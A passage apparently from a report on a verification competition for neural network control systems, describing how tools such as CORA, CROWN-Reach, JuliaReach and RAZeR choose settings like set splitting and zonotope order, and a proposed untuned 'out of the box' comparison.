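Current tools automate parts of this process. For most benchmarks, CORA automatically chooses whether to look for a proof or confirm a violation. It can also raise the degree for the neurons that matter most. It used recursive splitting for the standard navigation controller. In 2024, before its developers adopted this splitting, CORA stopped on that benchmark after 8 seconds without an answer.

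CROWN-Reach includes a branch-and-bound procedure that splits the initial set to tighten the result, but in the competition CROWN-Reach divided the set uniformly, with a different number of parts for each benchmark. JuliaReach's settings also vary from problem to problem. RAZeR can select how to reduce each generator of a zonotope, but the user still sets the zonotope's order.

In 2024 the organisers proposed an "out of the box" comparison in which developers could not tune their tools and would face unseen benchmarks. This would measure how well the tools choose their own settings, but the 2026 results do not include such a comparison.
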